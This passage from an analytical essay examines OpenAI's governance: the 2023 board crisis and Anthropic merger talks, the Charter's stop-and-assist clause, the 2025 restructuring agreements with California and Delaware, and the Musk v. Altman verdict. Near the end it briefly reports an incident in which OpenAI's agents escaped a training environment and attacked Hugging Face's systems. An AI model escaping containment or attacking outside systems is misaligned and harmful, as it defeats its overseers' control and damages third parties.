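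That last link is weaker because Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, more than a year after the talks, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. In 2023 his connection to the company was his marriage to Daniela Amodei, one of its leaders. OpenAI had accepted a closer connection. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman recruited Amodei to OpenAI the year after she married Karnofsky, who was on its board.

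In the excerpts of her testimony that Heath published, Toner says the directors had discussed conflicts of interest in some detail before the crisis, because many current and potential directors had ties to AI companies. They decided that a director's conflict was excessive if the person was closely involved with a company training advanced language models that would compete with OpenAI's. A past association with a grant-maker whose co-founder had married an Anthropic executive falls well short of that standard.

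But the directors had devised that standard to decide who could sit on the board. A vote on merging with a particular company calls for more caution. A careful board would have asked each director to disclose any ties to Anthropic, and perhaps asked those with ties to stay out of the decision. None of the accounts shows whether the directors did this, and the approach may not have got far enough for the question to arise.

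Other directors also had interests to disclose, and disqualifying witnesses for such ties would exclude people on both sides of the argument. D'Angelo's company Quora had a product, Poe, that used Anthropic's models, and according to Toner, Altman had complained about it earlier that year. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, held a large stake in OpenAI whose value a merger could have changed, though he testified that he was not concerned that Saturday about losing it.

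According to Sutskever, Toner told the other directors about the proposal, and he joined the call with Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was quietly arranging a deal for friends. Her connections are a reason to seek corroboration of her version, but they do not show that she acted for Anthropic.

### Comparing the talks with the stop-and-assist clause

The press reports, Sutskever's testimony and Toner's statements do not describe any director citing the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, although the talks can look like an attempt to carry it out. Whether the directors could have relied on the clause is a separate question.

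The board could have made a good case that Anthropic was a value-aligned, safety-conscious project. Its founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and governance, and they had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 to do safety research. Amodei had also contributed to the Charter. Hagey and Jin report that he was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less, discussed it on a podcast. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo arguing that the ideal AI company would be 75 percent devoted to the public good and 25 percent to the market.

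However, the same article attributes the split partly to quarrels over power and credit, and by 2023 Anthropic was competing hard for customers. A director who distrusted Amodei could have argued that a reputation for safety was also good for business, and the Charter leaves that judgment to the board.

The condition that the other project be close to AGI is much harder to meet. No director in any of the accounts compares Anthropic's chances with the Charter's example of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", or says that its research was close to AGI.

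Anthropic was also behind OpenAI. The clause applies when another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic spent about three years after ChatGPT's release catching up, with the lead changing only in late 2025. Most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, which could have ended OpenAI's lead but would not have put Anthropic close to AGI.

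The clause also requires OpenAI to assist the other project. The proposal fits this requirement in one sense, since it would have put OpenAI's researchers, models and computing power under the head of a rival laboratory. But it could also be seen as Anthropic assisting OpenAI, which had just fired its chief executive and needed a new one. The two companies would in any case have stopped competing, which is part of what OpenAI promises in the clause.

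Read literally, the clause did not apply. But OpenAI meant it to prevent a race, and the two companies had already been racing. Four people told Reuters that Altman ordered employees to rush out a chatbot in November 2022 after hearing rumors of Anthropic's, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. A director worried about this could have seen the appeal of combining the companies without believing that AGI was two years away. OpenAI's 2019 statement about its willingness to merge would have supported that view.

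There is stronger evidence that the board was looking for a chief executive. It approached at least four people about the job, and Amodei was the only one who ran a rival developer of large language models. If the directors had mainly been trying to end a race, they would have had little reason to consider a former head of GitHub as an alternative to Amodei. They also hired Shear that weekend, and Toner has said that they were not trying to slow OpenAI's work.

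The directors may have had both aims, and Toner's phrase "difficult options" suggests they were working through a list under pressure. Even if their immediate need that weekend was for someone to run the company, years of reading the Charter could explain why they considered merging with a competitor, an option most boards would have dismissed.

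## How the board gave way and who can enforce the Charter now, November 2023 to 2026

The directors kept their legal power after Sutskever changed his mind. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him, and no investor or employee could remove them. They gave way because they were about to be left in control of a company with almost no employees.

### How the staff won

Late on Sunday, 19 November 2023, the directors made Shear interim chief executive. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed an open letter warning that they might join the two men at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated them. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who feared that the company would otherwise be destroyed.

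The signers cited Toner's remark as a grievance against the board, complaining that the directors had told executives it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed. They also complained that the directors had never put any evidence for their allegations in writing, despite many requests.

Microsoft made it much less risky for OpenAI's staff to leave together. They had a lot to lose, because investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. But according to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for them all. Lightcap's estimate that the employees' equity was worth $25 billion to $29 billion was not an offer, but it shows how seriously executives took the idea of the staff moving to Microsoft.

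The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and nobody found out how many meant it. If the directors had waited to see, they would have risked a mass departure they could not undo. Murati, who knew the staff far better than they did, thought the danger was real.

On Tuesday night the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. In return, Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

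### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. On the day it published the summary, OpenAI gave Altman his board seat back and added three new directors.

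OpenAI did not publish the full findings. In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley objected that the company had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about Altman. They cited the number of interviews and documents, and wrote that they had found him forthcoming.

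Their reply does not answer the objection. The number of documents shows that the lawyers worked hard, but readers still cannot tell what they found about, for example, the GPT-4 approvals. The finding that Altman's conduct did not *mandate* removal is also weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it does not trust without proving that it had no other choice. WilmerHale accepted that this board had the discretion to do so.

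### A weak structure or a badly handled firing

One explanation for the directors' defeat is that no board in their position could have won. The charity had legal control of OpenAI, but the company depended on researchers who could leave and on computing power from Microsoft. Investors had accepted that they might lose their whole investment for the sake of the mission, but the staff had made no such promise, and their shares gave them good reason to side with whoever seemed most likely to keep the company growing.

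The other explanation is that these particular directors mishandled a case they could have won. They told Microsoft almost nothing in advance and gave the staff only one vague phrase about candor. They also promoted Murati without making sure she would defend the decision, although much of their evidence had come from her.

The second explanation fits the events of that week better. Nobody showed the staff the well-documented case against Altman, so they never had to weigh it against their money. If Murati and Sutskever had told the company on Friday afternoon what they had seen, many employees might still have been angry, but it is hard to imagine more than 700 of them signing that letter by Monday.

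Still, better preparation would help much less with a decision that was certain to make the staff poorer. Firing a chief executive need not reduce a company's value for long, but stopping work to help a competitor almost certainly would, however well the directors explained it. A board that invoked the stop-and-assist clause would therefore face a worse version of the structural problem than the 2023 board did.

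### What OpenAI promised two states

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 28 October 2025 it instead finished converting the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 percent of the shares.

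California's conditions are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with Attorney General Rob Bonta (California Department of Justice, 2025). Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come from a special class of share, Class N, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) adds that, under the company's certificate of incorporation, other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

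Paragraph 3 gives the company the same mission as the charity. Paragraph 8 puts that mission above profit only on "safety and security issues", where the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else they may weigh both. This protects the mission less than the earlier operating agreement, which until 2025 put the mission and the Charter's principles above profit in every decision.

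Paragraph 4 covers the Charter in one sentence: "The PBC will publish the 'OpenAI Charter,'" at its existing web address, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." OpenAI promises only to publish the Charter, and the rest of the sentence describes what the Charter is for.

California could argue that the description matters too. The memorandum lists paragraph 4 among OpenAI's "Representations", and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in reliance on their accuracy. If OpenAI kept the Charter on its website while openly disregarding it, its statement that it "will use" those principles would be false. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) supports this stronger reading. In it, Attorney General Kathy Jennings lists, among the commitments she secured, "the PBC using the principles"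 in the Charter to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in her office as calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

So OpenAI must publish the Charter, and the states have a fair argument that it must also be guided by it. Neither duty would require OpenAI to obey every sentence, because a company can use principles while deciding that one does not apply yet or that another matters more. Not For Private Gain, which welcomed the concession as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, acknowledges that the clause would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

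Other paragraphs of the memorandum suggest that the Charter's text has little protection. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move out of the state. Changing the Charter is not on that list, or on the list of company actions that need the Foundation's written approval. The memorandum also identifies the Charter by its web address instead of attaching a copy. If OpenAI edited the page, the two sides could disagree about which version it had promised to publish.

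### The principles of April 2026

Six months later, OpenAI published a second set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman predicts that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first.

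Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman's text does not go that far. He neither mentioned the Charter nor withdrew it, and he promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". On 24 June 2026, two months after he wrote this, OpenAI's website still carried the 2018 Charter, including the step-aside clause, under a statement that it "describes the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

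OpenAI therefore had two statements of principle that summer and had not explained how they fit together. The Charter has the better claim to be in force, because it is the one OpenAI named in its agreement with California. But the chief executive's list is probably the better guide to how the company expects to behave. In May 2025 he had already defended removing the caps on investors' profits. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, quotes him arguing that the caps made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Someone who thinks this way may also doubt the value of stopping to help one competitor while several others carry on.

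### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk's lawsuit offered the best chance of a court ruling on OpenAI's founding promises. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust created by his donations and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

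Musk's lawyers used the 2023 crisis to attack Altman's honesty and to argue that the charity had not really been in control, so the jury heard from Toner, McCauley and Murati. Their testimony is more useful to historians than it was to Musk, because his claims did not depend on whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Musk could sue at all. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) summarizes briefs filed on 30 April, in which his lawyers relied on a statute that they said allows donors to sue if a charity solicited them. OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that his gifts came with no conditions.

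The jury reached neither question because all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. They returned the verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation. It was advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted it at once and dismissed both claims "as untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

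The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) points out. They did not decide whether there had been a trust or whether anyone had breached it, and their verdict settled nothing about the Charter's legal force. Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", as reported in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk wrote that the only open question was *when* Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

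### Who could act if the clause applied today

The question is less hypothetical than it was in 2023 because Anthropic overtook OpenAI in late 2025. Anthropic's lead removes one of the reasons the clause did not fit the merger talks, though being ahead is not the same as being close to AGI.

The company's own board could act most directly, since it runs the business. Its freedom to do so may depend on whether stopping to assist a rival counts as a safety and security issue. If it does, the directors must disregard what shareholders would lose. There is a good argument that it does, because OpenAI wrote the assistance clause to prevent an unsafe race. Shareholders would answer that abandoning the market is a business decision. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by the campaigners Aguilar and Bracy (2026), says the company's articles do not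 define "safety and security issue". It was written after OpenAI had filed its first papers for a public share sale, which would add many more shareholders with an interest in the answer.

The OpenAI Foundation could enforce the Charter by replacing the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Halting releases would fulfill part of the promise to stop competing, but the committee cannot order the company's researchers to help Anthropic.

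Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum might give the Foundation a little more power. The company must give the Foundation free access to the research, models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree. The board could try to use this access to assist another project, but the same paragraph requires any sharing of advanced research to preserve the value of the intellectual property, which would be difficult if the recipient were a competitor. A full merger or a sale of the company would need the Foundation's written approval, so the Foundation could refuse one.

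Most of the people who hold these powers sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counts 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, nine of whom are also on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation also gave Christiano a seat on that committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano have two of the 11 votes, too few to replace anyone on their own. The Foundation would also receive extra shares if the company's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this gives even the charity a reason to prefer speed.

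Outside OpenAI, the two attorneys general are in the strongest position to enforce the Charter. Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries, whom her office identifies as "all of humanity". California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California officials may also meet senior company managers every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. They could use these meetings to ask how OpenAI would judge that a rival was close to AGI. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish any plans it had for carrying out the clause.

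California has shown that it will investigate OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* describes an inquiry by Bonta's office into an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But that inquiry began after the damage, and it concerns an event that clearly happened. To enforce the stop-and-assist clause, an attorney general would have to convince a judge that a rival was about to build AGI and that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission by continuing to compete. The directors could cite the Charter's line about staying on the cutting edge in their defense.
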